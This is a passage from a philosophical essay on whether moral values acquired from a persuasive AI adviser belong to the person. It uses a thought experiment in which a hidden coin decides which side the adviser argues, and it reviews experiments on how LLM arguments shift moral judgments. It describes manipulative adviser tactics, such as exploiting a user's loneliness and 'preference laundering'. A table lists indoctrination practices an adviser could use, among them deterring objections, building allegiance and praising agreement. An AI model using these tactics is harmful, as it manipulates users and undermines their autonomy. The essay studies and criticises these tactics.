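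A critic could reply that few upbringings have as much influence as Mara's adviser. Children also listen to friends, teachers and books, which often contradict their parents, so perhaps a dependence of 0.5 is harmless and a dependence of 1 is not. This may be true of many values, but we would hesitate to tell a thoughtful adult that her faith isn't her own just because she would almost certainly have had a different one if another family had raised her.

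One could also accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, that most people's values are no more their own than Mara's. Garnett (2015) describes a similar argument about free will, aimed at compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. On this argument, if we can be free when natural forces determine all our actions, we should be just as free when a manipulator determines them. Opponents of compatibilism conclude that we would not be free in either case. The encyclopedia's distinction between basic and *ideal* autonomy allows a more moderate response. Perhaps Mara, the twins and almost everyone else fall short of the ideal of being fully authentic and free of manipulative influence, but can still own their values in the ordinary sense.

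Some upbringings are unacceptable, so the parity argument does not show that everything an adviser might do is acceptable. The argument fails if advisers differ from parents in a way that affects whether a value is the person's own.

### How an adviser differs from a parent

Mara's adviser influenced her when she was already an adult. A child's first values don't replace anything, but a later influence can destroy values that a person has developed herself. (Schoenfield's contrast between early and late beliefs concerned whether they are justified, not whose they are.) In one of Mele's cases, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind, and manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight. He argues that she is not responsible for what she does the next morning, partly because she was responsible for her old values and they would have ruled out even wanting to do it.

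Mele contrasts this with Phil, a kind man who believes that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly replace this belief with its opposite, and the next day Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele doubts that most readers would deny that Phil is responsible for helping. A late influence therefore seems to matter most when it overturns what the person already cared about. Mara had no view about creating happy people, and her new view grew out of a belief she already held about suffering.

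The adviser is also far better at arguing than Mara is, but a parent has an even greater advantage over a four-year-old. Skill doesn't always threaten ownership, either. Beddor (2023) describes a teacher who patiently guides a student through the proof of Pythagoras' theorem until the student can prove it herself. The teacher has caused her to believe the theorem but has not indoctrinated her.

The test is how the adviser uses its skill. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learned a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could use them to overcome that user's resistance. If an adviser knew Mara was lonely and hinted that people who care about future generations always have plenty of friends, it would be exploiting a weakness unrelated to the question. Appealing to her values is harder to judge. *Persuasion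 in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) links successful persuasion to arguments framed in terms of the listener's own values, and cautions that such framing may bypass critical reflection. But an honest friend would also try to convince her by arguing from what she already believes. Mara's adviser did this when it began with the suffering child, and that seems to make her conclusion more her own.

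Another difference is that Mara heard from only one source, whereas a child whose parents and teachers disagree has to decide between them and so contributes something of her own. But some children in closed communities hear from only one source for eighteen years, and Mara heard from hers for an hour. If hearing from only one source is a problem, it is a much bigger problem for those children.

It could become as big a problem for someone who consults the same adviser every day. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives gradually become the user's preferences through long interaction. Choosing the adviser would not be enough to make the resulting preferences hers. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin for an experiment,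 then decides that it is too dangerous and finds that she can't get rid of the craving. She no longer has the craving autonomously, even though she acquired it autonomously.

The arbitrariness of the coin can be a good reason for Mara to lose confidence in her view, but it doesn't make the view someone else's. From a child's point of view, which parents she gets is just as arbitrary, even though parents usually teach what they believe. Suppose a nurse accidentally swaps two babies in a hospital, and each grows up with the values of the family that took her home. Their values are no less their own than those of the other babies on the ward.

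The company also hid the coin from Mara, which is a better objection because it concerns something that actually happened. If she had known about the coin, she might have asked to hear the other side before making up her mind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that the person authentically endorses their new beliefs. Mara's conversation fits parts of both definitions, since the arguments were honest but she did not understand why she was hearing those and not others. The report adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. The damage is at least partly reversible, since she now knows about the coin and can reconsider.

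Finally, Mara already had values and habits of thought with which she could resist, while a small child has very few. This should count in the adviser's favour, but the company's tests suggest that her resistance never had a chance. She still used her judgment, since she understood the arguments, raised objections and got relevant answers. One could say that an adviser who is certain to win has in effect bypassed that judgment, but someone who loses to a much better chess player still chooses their own moves. The adviser would have come much closer to bypassing her judgment if it had won by exhausting her or by burying her objections in irrelevant detail.

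### Indoctrination

These comparisons suggest that some upbringings and some advisers are objectionable for the same reasons. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, try to identify those reasons. They think other philosophers have focused too much on the accidental origins of beliefs, when the real worry is often indoctrination.

Their example is Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. A radical aunt once interested him in a feminist book, but his seminary teachers chastised him for it and he lost his sympathy for such ideas. When his aunt tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because of how he was raised, she may mean that his education trained him not to take the other side seriously, rather than making the harmless point that he might have grown up elsewhere.

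DiPaolo and Simpson define indoctrination by its methods, and allow that a teacher can indoctrinate without intending to. They suggest five characteristic practices. An AI adviser could engage in all of them:

| Practice | What it involves | How an adviser might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Discouraging critical questions and doubts | Treating an objection as a sign of bad character |
| Allegiance-building | Making acceptance a matter of loyalty to a group | Telling the user that people like her all hold this view |
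| Credibility-prejudicing | Teaching people in advance to distrust opponents | Saying that critics are only making excuses for themselves |
| Affective conditioning | Attaching pride to acceptance and shame to rejection | Praising her whenever she agrees |
| Repetition | Endorsing the belief far more often than teaching requires | Bringing it up in conversations about other things |

Indoctrination comes in degrees and need not involve all of these practices. DiPaolo and Simpson's clearest case is a child in a strict religious community that isolates her from outside information. They think a graduate student among like-minded scholars, as Cohen was, may show some of the signs. They do not object to a parent who sternly tells a toddler not to touch the stove, because the toddler is too young to reason about it and indoctrination bypasses or inhibits a person's rational capacities *unnecessarily*.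 An adviser talking to an adult therefore has much less excuse than a parent for avoiding argument.

They also claim that indoctrination is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it produces more false beliefs than true ones where people actually use it. They argue that even a devout Christian should accept this, because she thinks most indoctrination leads to other religions or to atheism. If you learn that a surprising headline came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, you should conclude that it is probably false, not merely ignore it. Similarly, someone who discovers that her teachers indoctrinated her should lose confidence in what they taught her, although indoctrination is presumably more reliable than *The Onion*.

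The claim about anti-reliability is open to doubt, because rival creeds agree about a lot. A strict religious school may use the same methods to teach children that stealing is wrong and that outsiders are damned, and many of the beliefs it instils may be true. The claim is more plausible for the doctrines on which the creeds disagree. DiPaolo and Simpson add that people should still lose confidence, though less of it, if indoctrination is merely unreliable.

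By their standards, Mara's adviser did not indoctrinate her. It welcomed her objections, did not disparage people who disagreed, and left her alone afterwards. It did leave out the case for the other side, and DiPaolo and Simpson treat controlling which reasons a person encounters as a possible part of indoctrination. But she could have looked up the other side at any time that week. One-sided advice becomes much more like indoctrination when the adviser also discourages the person from looking. This feature is central to the account of the philosopher Chris Ranalli, whose work is the subject of Big Think's *The philosophy of indoctrination and how to fix it*. He argues that indoctrination is about sealing a belief off from the rest of the world.

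DiPaolo and Simpson advise people who suspect indoctrination to investigate what happened to them, for example by questioning old teachers or spending time in other communities. If Mara kept a transcript, she can do this more easily than Ernest could, because she can check whether the adviser answered her objections or merely made her embarrassed to have raised them. She can't learn from the transcript which arguments the adviser left out, so she would have to look for those elsewhere.

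The coin gives her reason for doubt whether or not the adviser indoctrinated her, so even a transcript that shows no indoctrination should not restore her confidence. Indoctrination is a more serious worry than the coin for ownership, because it interferes with the abilities a person would need to make a value her own. DiPaolo and Simpson regard it as a wrong against people's intellectual autonomy, apart from any false beliefs it produces.

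Researchers have begun to look for such interference in real conversations with AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the term "value judgment distortion" for cases in which an AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect her authentic values. One example is a user who adopts the AI's confident moral verdicts without critical engagement, which does not describe Mara. The general definition is harder to apply to her, because it compares the user's new judgment with values that are already authentically hers, and before she met the adviser Mara had no view about whether creating happy people is good.

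## The view that there was no settled value to find

Perhaps the two conversations could lead Mara to opposite values because nothing about her had settled which of them she would accept if she thought it through. If so, neither adviser talked her out of her real view about creating happy people, because she didn't have one. Most of the doubts about her conviction assume that the question she and Tails Mara answered differently already had an answer.

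Sometimes there is a fact about what a person wants before she knows what it is. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew. If Mara's question is like Fred's, one of the two conversations brought her closer to what she would want if she knew more, and the other took her further from it.

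### What a fully informed Mara would want

Better information often seems to improve what we want. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it contained poison. *Full-information accounts* extend this idea by defining a person's good as, roughly, whatever she would want for herself if she knew all about the lives open to her and could imagine them vividly. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critic of these accounts, describes them in terms of what a person's fully informed self, her "Ideal Advisor", would have her pursue.

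As Murphy (1999) explains, Henry Sidgwick's and Peter Railton's accounts require perfect or full information, while Richard Brandt's requires only established facts. Railton also asks what the informed person would want her *actual* self to want, since someone who knows everything may have little use for a library card. Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) examines Brandt's account, in which a person goes through "cognitive psychotherapy" by repeatedly and vividly picturing every piece of available information that could affect her desires. What she still wants afterwards is rational for her to want.

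These are theories of what is good for the person herself, and Mara is asking about the value of creating other people. But we could use the same method for any value by asking what a fully informed Mara would care about. We would then know which adviser was right about her, provided that every way of fully informing her led her to care about the same things.

Velleman doubts that it would, because the same facts can be represented in different ways. Suppose a couple decide not to have a third child. Mara could picture a family of four carrying on as before, or seventy years of somebody's life, from the first day at school to the grandchildren, none of which will now happen. Both pictures are vivid and accurate, but the second is much more likely to make her feel that something has been lost. She could follow an instruction to picture the facts vividly by using either one. If she used both,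 she would still have to decide how long to spend on each and which to finish with. Mara's two possible advisers may have differed in just this way, since neither told her anything false.

Sobel (1994) raises a similar problem about experience in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, which argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, a person would need to know what each is like, and descriptions may not be enough. But living one life changes how she would experience the next. One of Sobel's examples is the life of an Amish person who knows nothing of the alternatives. Someone who has already lived in a city can't find out at first hand what that life is like, because she would bring her knowledge of the city with her. If she lived the Amish life first, it would change how she experienced the city.

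One possible fix is to make her forget each life before she starts the next, then give her back all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts this helps. She would remember loving the farm as a farmer and despising it as a city-dweller, and would still need some standpoint from which to weigh the two reactions against each other.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices such as whether to live a religious or a secular life, or whether to spend one's life in business or in the arts. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains and become a somewhat different person in doing so. Rosati argues that appreciating a life fully requires the traits of someone who lives it, and that nobody can have all the relevant traits at once. So there may be no single point of view from which a person could fully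 appreciate all her possible lives.

Rosati also asks why a person should obey her fully informed self, even if she had only one. According to Beaulieu's summary in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that a full-information account identifies a person with her present motivations, which may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that these ideals can count among the person's motivations too. This seems right, and it helps someone whose ideals are clear. It may not help Mara, because if she wants to be compassionate and open-minded, both Maras can claim to have managed that.

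### Reflection that ends in different places

In a 2021 essay on idealized values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith extended these worries from a person's own good to everything she values. He examined the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, because she would value it after some ideal process of reflection. This view had been his best guess about what value is, but he came to think it could not give him the authoritative standard he had hoped for.

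The view would be harmless but unnecessary for an imaginary robot with a slot for its goal, in which engineers have written "maximize paperclips". They could make the robot as clever and well informed as they liked without changing the slot, and they could read the slot to find out what the robot values. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a jumble of desires, habits and half-formed principles that reflection is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. On this view, a person's real values are whatever the right way of reflecting produces, so we can't pick the right way by checking whether it preserved her real values.

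He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She could regard the book as brainwashing or as a more compelling vision of life that she hasn't yet seen, and she would certainly take the second view after reading it. Her ideal self is an egoist if ideal reflection includes reading the book, but may be an altruist if it doesn't.

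Mara might hope to rule out her own conversation by treating persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. Carlsmith finds three problems with this test. First, it would make people's attachment to whichever town they grew up in suspect, though that is hardly brainwashing. Second, people usually distrust such influences because they don't track the truth, which is no objection if there is no independent truth to track. Third, the test is too narrow, because it wouldn't catch something like the novel, which persuades through its content. Mara's adviser is somewhere in between, since it could have convinced her of either view about creating happy people but not of just anything.

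Letting Mara decide how she ought to reflect may not settle the matter, because she may be as undecided about that as she was about happy people. She might trust slow reading on one day and long conversations on another. If we ask instead how an *ideal* Mara would choose to reflect, we need to know which Mara is ideal, which raises the same problem again. It also isn't enough that Mara approves of the way she reflected. She may well think that her hour with the adviser was an excellent way to reflect, since it showed her something important, but Tails Mara would think the same of her own hour, and a brainwasher could make his victims say the same of what he did to them.

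All reasonable ways of reflecting might still lead to the same values in the end. The direction Mara's adviser took her in for an hour is poor evidence of where she would be after ten years. Carlsmith takes the possibility of convergence seriously, and he also points out that reflection could rule out many values without settling on a single answer. Few of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as possible, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about much else. Similarly, all the Maras described so far think it would be bad to create a child whose life would contain only suffering. Her values might be unsettled only on the question that the coin decided.

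When reflection does leave a question open, Carlsmith thinks the person has to settle it by choosing. She can treat her possible selves as advisers and give their opinions as much weight as she likes, but what she would have thought under other conditions is just another fact for her to respond to. When a friend worried that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that he could refuse to accept that self's authority. So Mara has to decide for herself what to value, and she can take both the coin and Tails Mara into account without being bound by either.

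This makes the choice sound arbitrary. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete answer, but he expects such choices to differ from picking one of two identical bales of hay, because they don't leave a person indifferent. But Mara was close to indifferent before the conversation and isn't now. If she chooses today, she will probably keep the value she has, and if the coin had landed tails, she would probably have kept the other one. Her strong feelings show that the choice matters to her, but not that she made it independently of the coin.

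### Spread

Yudkowsky had met the same difficulty in 2004, when he proposed that a very powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He called the lack of a single answer to this *spread*. For example, there is spread if a person has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or impossible to calculate, but none if she will predictably want one.

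Yudkowsky distinguishes spread from *muddle*, or inconsistency. A person is muddled if she would refuse a banana when she had one and complain when she didn't. Mara's case has a lot of spread but little muddle, because she is happy with her view and Tails Mara would be happy with hers. There would be more muddle if each of them wished she had met the other adviser.

Yudkowsky thinks that uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect hundreds or even millions of later decisions. Mara's new view might influence where she gives money, how she votes and whether she has another child. He adds that a person's wish to be better can also reduce spread. For example, somebody who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer.

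Yudkowsky's proposal deals with spread by leaving options open until people decide for themselves. It also requires more agreement to steer people towards something than to stop them from doing something they would regret. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, a trustee who looked after Mara's savings and knew about the coin should be as hesitant to commit them all to the fertility charity as to commit them to something that would rule it out.

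He offers no formula for spread, but variance is a natural measure. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to argue for or against a value V, and let *a* and *b* be a person's chances of ending up with V in each case. Her overall chance is then p = (a + b)/2, and the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). The part of it that comes from the adviser's side is (a − b)²/4. Since a − b is the adviser dependence, d, the proportion of the spread due to the adviser's side is

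share = d² / (4p(1 − p))

Here is how it works out for four people:

| Person | Holds V if adviser argues for it | Holds V if adviser argues against it | Dependence | Variance | Share due to adviser's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Typical person in the earlier example | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2475 | 25% |
| Waverer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Settled believer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no spread to divide |

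The waverer and the settled believer both have a dependence of 0. The believer would hold V whatever the adviser did. The waverer's view is as unpredictable as Mara's, but it depends on her mood or on which objection occurs to her rather than on the adviser. Low dependence therefore does not show that a person had a settled value. A person may also have a settled value despite high dependence after one conversation. If both Maras went on thinking and eventually agreed, the coin would only have determined where they started. Agreement after hearing both sides would be a sign of this, although the order in which they heard them might matter too.

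Yudkowsky doubted that a single grand theory of what to value was waiting to be discovered. He thought it more likely that people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". They couldn't avoid making it by asking what they would decide. If someone's only method is to ask what a wiser version of themselves would think, and that wiser version uses the same method, neither ever answers the question.

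### What makes a value correct

Whether any of this should reassure Mara depends on what makes a value correct, if anything does. This question belongs to *metaethics*.

Moral realists believe there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If there is such a fact about whether creating happy people is good in itself, then either Mara or Tails Mara is wrong, however long each reflects. Mara's lack of a settled view does not make both answers right for her, just as having no settled opinion about the age of the universe would not make every answer to that question right. Her reflection can lead to different answers, and a realist should treat this as a sign that it is unreliable on this question. The earlier argument for returning to even odds then applies in full.

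Realism about personal values can seem silly. Kirwin suggests that one plausible reason is that we find it perfectly acceptable for people to differ in them. If you like vanilla ice cream and I like peanut butter cup, neither of us has made a mistake. If Mara had asked the adviser whether to take up the cello or the piano, and it had chosen by tossing a coin, she could accept that and go on practising. But most people who disagree about creating happy people think there is something to be right or wrong about.

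If the American philosopher Sharon Street is right, Mara's case might be more like the cello than it seems. On Street's view, called *constructivism*, a judgment about what a person has reason to do is correct for that person if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. There is no further fact for all these judgments to match. A person can still be wrong by her own standards, for example if she thinks she has reason to smoke but also thinks her health matters far more than the pleasure.

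Whether Mara or Tails Mara is mistaken depends on the values Mara had before she met the adviser. If those values, taken together, already implied that creating happy people is good, Tails Mara would have been mistaken by the standards she started with. If they implied that it isn't, Mara is mistaken. But if they were compatible with both views, there was no correct answer for her to find, and each Mara could now be right by the values she now holds.

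"Could" is needed because a new conviction also has to fit the person's other judgments. Suppose Mara now believes that creating happy people is good, but has kept all her other judgments, including a strong sense that nothing can be better unless it is better for somebody. That judgment counts against her new one. Her new belief would fit better if the conversation had also led her to give that principle less weight. On a constructivist view, a more thorough conversion can therefore make a person more likely to be right, which is uncomfortable for anyone who worries about persuasive advisers.

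Street accepts other uncomfortable results. She imagines a Caligula who values torturing people for fun and whose values are entirely consistent. On her view he makes no mistake about his reasons, though the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock him up. Many philosophers think this is enough to refute her. They would say that an adviser that gradually gave someone a consistent set of cruel values had led that person into error, even if the person's own values now implied otherwise.

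Street's case for constructivism starts from a worry similar to Mara's. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value. If moral facts are independent of us, Street argues, realists must say either that evolution pushed us towards those facts by luck or that it favoured ancestors who detected them. She considers the second claim bad science. She concludes that we should stop believing in independent moral facts and keep our values. So learning where a value came from can lead a philosopher to doubt the value or to doubt realism. The coin gives Mara much less reason to doubt realism, because it affected only one conviction of one person, and a realist can easily accept that one person got something wrong.

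Mara is unlikely to be certain about metaethics, so she might try to allow for both possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that her question had no settled answer and that her view is now right by her own lights. She gives the other 60 per cent to there being an answer she could get wrong, in which case the coin leaves her at even odds. The chance that she is not mistaken is then

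0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7

Tails Mara could give the same figure for the opposite view without contradicting Mara, because most of the extra confidence comes from cases in which each is right relative to herself. The judge who sold tickets on the coin can pay out only if there is a right answer that both Maras could have missed. If she refunds everyone whenever there isn't, the ticket is worth the same as before the conversation. So although Mara puts the chance that she has avoided a mistake at 0.7, she has no more reason than before to think that Tails Mara would have made one.

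So on Street's view the justification question becomes less serious, and it may disappear if Mara can be confident that her earlier values left the matter open. (This differs from a permissive case, in which one of the two beliefs may still be false.) The ownership question remains, because someone else's efforts may have made a value correct by Mara's present standards. If anything, this question is more pressing when there is no fact for an adviser to help Mara discover, because an adviser who makes the decision for her takes away a choice that was hers to make.

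### Growing into a value

One answer is that Mara can make the value her own from now on, whatever she was like when she acquired it. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people do this in her 2018 book *Aspiration*. Her examples include a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student acts on what Callard calls *proleptic reasons*, which anticipate a value that she only partly grasps so far. She doesn't love the music yet, so she can't be acting on a full appreciation of its value, but she wants more than a good grade, since she would be disappointed to get one and still find the music dull. By listening, practising and noticing what she misses, she gradually becomes someone who loves the music for itself.

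Callard thinks the student is partly responsible for who she becomes, even though she couldn't have chosen it with full understanding at the start. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she seems not to have changed at a deep level, and if they don't, it is hard to see how she can have changed herself. Callard avoids this familiar puzzle by explaining the earlier self in terms of the later one. The student's early efforts make sense in light of the music lover she is trying to become.

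Before the conversation, Mara was not aspiring to care about future people. She only wanted to know whether their happiness gave anyone a reason to create them. She was less like the music student than like someone who happens to hear a concert and comes to love the music. But she could begin to aspire now. She might spend a year reading about population ethics, talking to people who chose to have large families and people who chose not to have children, and learning what she would have to do to act on her view when it is inconvenient. By the end of the year, her own work would be a good part of why she held the value.

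L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why Mara could not simply have looked ahead and chosen. Some experiences teach a person what something is like when nothing else could, and also change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Beforehand, a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't assign it a value by imagining it. Afterwards, she will judge it with preferences that parenthood has given her. Becoming a vampire would be similar, because even if every vampire said it was wonderful, they would be judging it with preferences they gained by becoming vampires.

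Paul suggests that in such cases a person can sometimes choose based on whether she wants to *discover* who she will become, without pretending to know how well it will go. This would be a good way for Mara to approach a conversation that she expected to change her. She could choose to find out what she would think after an hour with a very good advocate, and accept the result as something she had signed up for. But Mara thought she was getting advice. An hour of argument is also much less transformative than parenthood, since she could have fully understood both conclusions before reaching either. She could have compared the alternatives in advance better than Paul's prospective parent could, but the company's secrecy prevented her from doing so.

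### Whether the coin chose who she became

One objection to this appeal to growth is that Tails Mara could grow in the same way. She could spend a year reading, and volunteer with lonely old people instead of visiting large families. By the end she would be just as devoted to the people who already exist. On this objection, both women would have worked hard for their values, but the coin toss would still have determined which values those were.

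Callard's student can give a good reply, because chance often decides where aspiration begins. She may have signed up for the music class because the pottery class was full. Ten years later, her love of Schubert owes far more to the listening she has done since than to the full pottery class, and she could have got bored and left at many points.

The last point matters most, because if there was a real chance that Mara's year would lead her to give up the value, her keeping it reflects something about her. If the same adviser accompanies her all year, suggesting the books and explaining away the disappointments, she may have no more chance of changing her mind than she had in the first hour. The year would then prolong the adviser's influence without her contributing much. She needs to meet some resistance that the adviser has not arranged, though she doesn't have to work alone, since people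 usually learn music with teachers.

Growing into the value can help with ownership in this way but still do very little for Mara's confidence in it. Visiting happy families will teach her what it is like to care about them, but not whether their absence would have been a loss, which is what she and Tails Mara disagree about. Her later gladness is also weak evidence. If she has another child because of what the adviser told her, she will love the child and be unable to wish that the coin had landed tails. But Tails Mara might spend the same years looking after a neighbour and be unable to wish it had landed heads.

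The coin determined only which of two opinions Mara came to hold, both consistent with her character. It left her kindness, her curiosity and her horror of suffering as they were, so it is also an exaggeration to say that it determined who she became. If it had determined all of these, nobody would be left who could later accept or reject the result on her own terms. Mara can still do that. She could get the company to show her the conversation she would have had if the coin had landed the other way, find neither case compelling, and decide which of the two people she would rather be. If nothing about her settled the question before, this is the closest she can come to settling it herself, although she will already have spent a week as one of those people.

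## How far moral views follow the side an AI argues

Mara's adviser dependence is 1 because the story was written that way. How much real people should worry about their own convictions depends partly on how high adviser dependence usually is and whether it stays that high after the conversation. The best way to find out is to randomly choose which side the adviser argues for each of many people, as the company did for Mara.

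Few researchers have done this with moral questions. Most have had the AI argue against each participant's initial view, or argue the same side of a political issue to everyone. We can learn something about dependence from those experiments only by making extra assumptions.

### Advisers with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, ran the study closest to the case of Mara's coin. They built two advisers on the language model GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that people must follow certain moral rules even when breaking them would do more good. The other argued from utilitarianism, which holds that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall.

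In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the advisers. Participants discussed each dilemma with their adviser and then judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 once more without an adviser.

Each dilemma asks whether it is appropriate to harm somebody. In ten of them the harm would do more good than it cost, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten it would not, so both principles say to reject it. Let C be the proportion of conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and N the proportion of non-conflicting ones. The standard method for separating the two inclinations takes her utilitarian score to be

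U = N − C

because someone who ignored consequences would treat both kinds of dilemma alike. Her deontological score is then

D = C / (1 − U)

which estimates how often she rejects harm when consequences have not already decided the matter for her. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten non-conflicting dilemmas and six of the ten conflicting ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86. (For a perfect utilitarian, U is 1 and D would require dividing by zero, so Lyu and colleagues left such people out.)

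They report the scores on a rescaled version with a standard deviation of about 1. The averages were:

| Score | Adviser | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

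Each adviser clearly raised people's scores for the principle it argued for and had little effect on their scores for the other principle. Just after the conversations, the two groups were 0.90 standard deviations apart on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73.

Adviser dependence is a difference between probabilities, so these gaps need converting, which Lyu and colleagues do not do. Suppose we count a person as holding the deontological principle if her score is above the midpoint between the two groups' averages, and that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Just after the conversations, 67.4 per cent of people who talked to the deontological adviser would then hold the principle, compared with 32.6 per cent of those who talked to the utilitarian adviser. The dependence would be about 0.35,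 falling to 0.21 after two weeks. For the utilitarian principle, it would be 0.38 just after the conversations and 0.28 two weeks later. Any other cut-off would give lower figures.

These people's views depended much less on their adviser than Mara's did. By the earlier formula for spread, a dependence of 0.35 means the adviser's side accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in who ends up holding the principle.

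A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without an adviser. The same conversion gives a dependence of about 0.28 for the deontological principle and 0.48 for the utilitarian one. Almost all of the gap in deontological scores came from the deontological adviser, since people who talked to the utilitarian one scored about the same as the control group. This experiment has no data from two weeks later.

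The main weakness of the two-week result is that participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Lyu and colleagues think the shifts lasted because people had internalised the arguments, and they chose a two-week gap partly to limit the effects of memory. But someone who remembers her earlier answer to a dilemma can repeat it without having changed her principles. Also, 34 of the 160 people who signed up did not finish all three rounds.

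### Advisers that oppose a person's first answer

The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* used more ordinary cases, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight such acts were, from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, and in the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

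The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a side at random. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings in the neutral rounds hardly changed on average.

We can't calculate adviser dependence from these results, because almost nobody heard an argument for what they already thought. Another problem is that extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them a second time, even if nobody has argued with them. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at high and low ratings from the neutral rounds. Neither had moved just after the conversation, so the chatbot had changed people's answers. But by the two-week follow-up, the high ratings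 from the neutral rounds had fallen, while the ones the chatbot had argued down stayed about where they were, so the chatbot's effect on high ratings had shrunk. This counts against the paper's claim that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, and the further changes after the first day were not statistically significant.

On average, people also stayed on their original side of the scale, coming to think that a bad act was somewhat less bad or that a minor one was somewhat worse. Mara, by contrast, had no view at first and then formed one.

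People sometimes reverse their moral views completely. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan on two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by pulling a switch that sends it towards one person instead. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Participants rated the sacrifice on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to take a side. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it. Participants read the argument aloud and then answered again.

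In the switch case, 32 per cent of participants changed sides, and in the footbridge case, 37 per cent did. Even a change from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted.

With one assumption, we can turn these into estimates of dependence. Assume that an adviser who agreed with people would have left all their answers as they were. Let q be the proportion of participants who accept the sacrifice at first, *a* the proportion who would come to accept it if the adviser argued for it, and *b* the proportion who would stop accepting it if the adviser argued against it. Then q + *a* would accept it after the first adviser and q − *b* after the second, so

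dependence = (q + *a*) − (q − *b*) = *a* + *b*

This is also the proportion who reversed when everybody heard an argument against their own view, so the dependence would be 0.32 for the switch and 0.37 for the footbridge. Some people probably change their answer to a hard dilemma the second time they see it, whatever they heard in between, which would make the real figures lower. These estimates are still close to the figures from the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, although the two teams used different methods.

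Tamura and colleagues did not follow participants up. They also had no comparison group that heard arguments from a human, so their experiment cannot show that the source mattered. Other research suggests that it may not matter much. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants, in which advice from ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as advice from experts. ChatGPT's advice did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant.

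### What people notice

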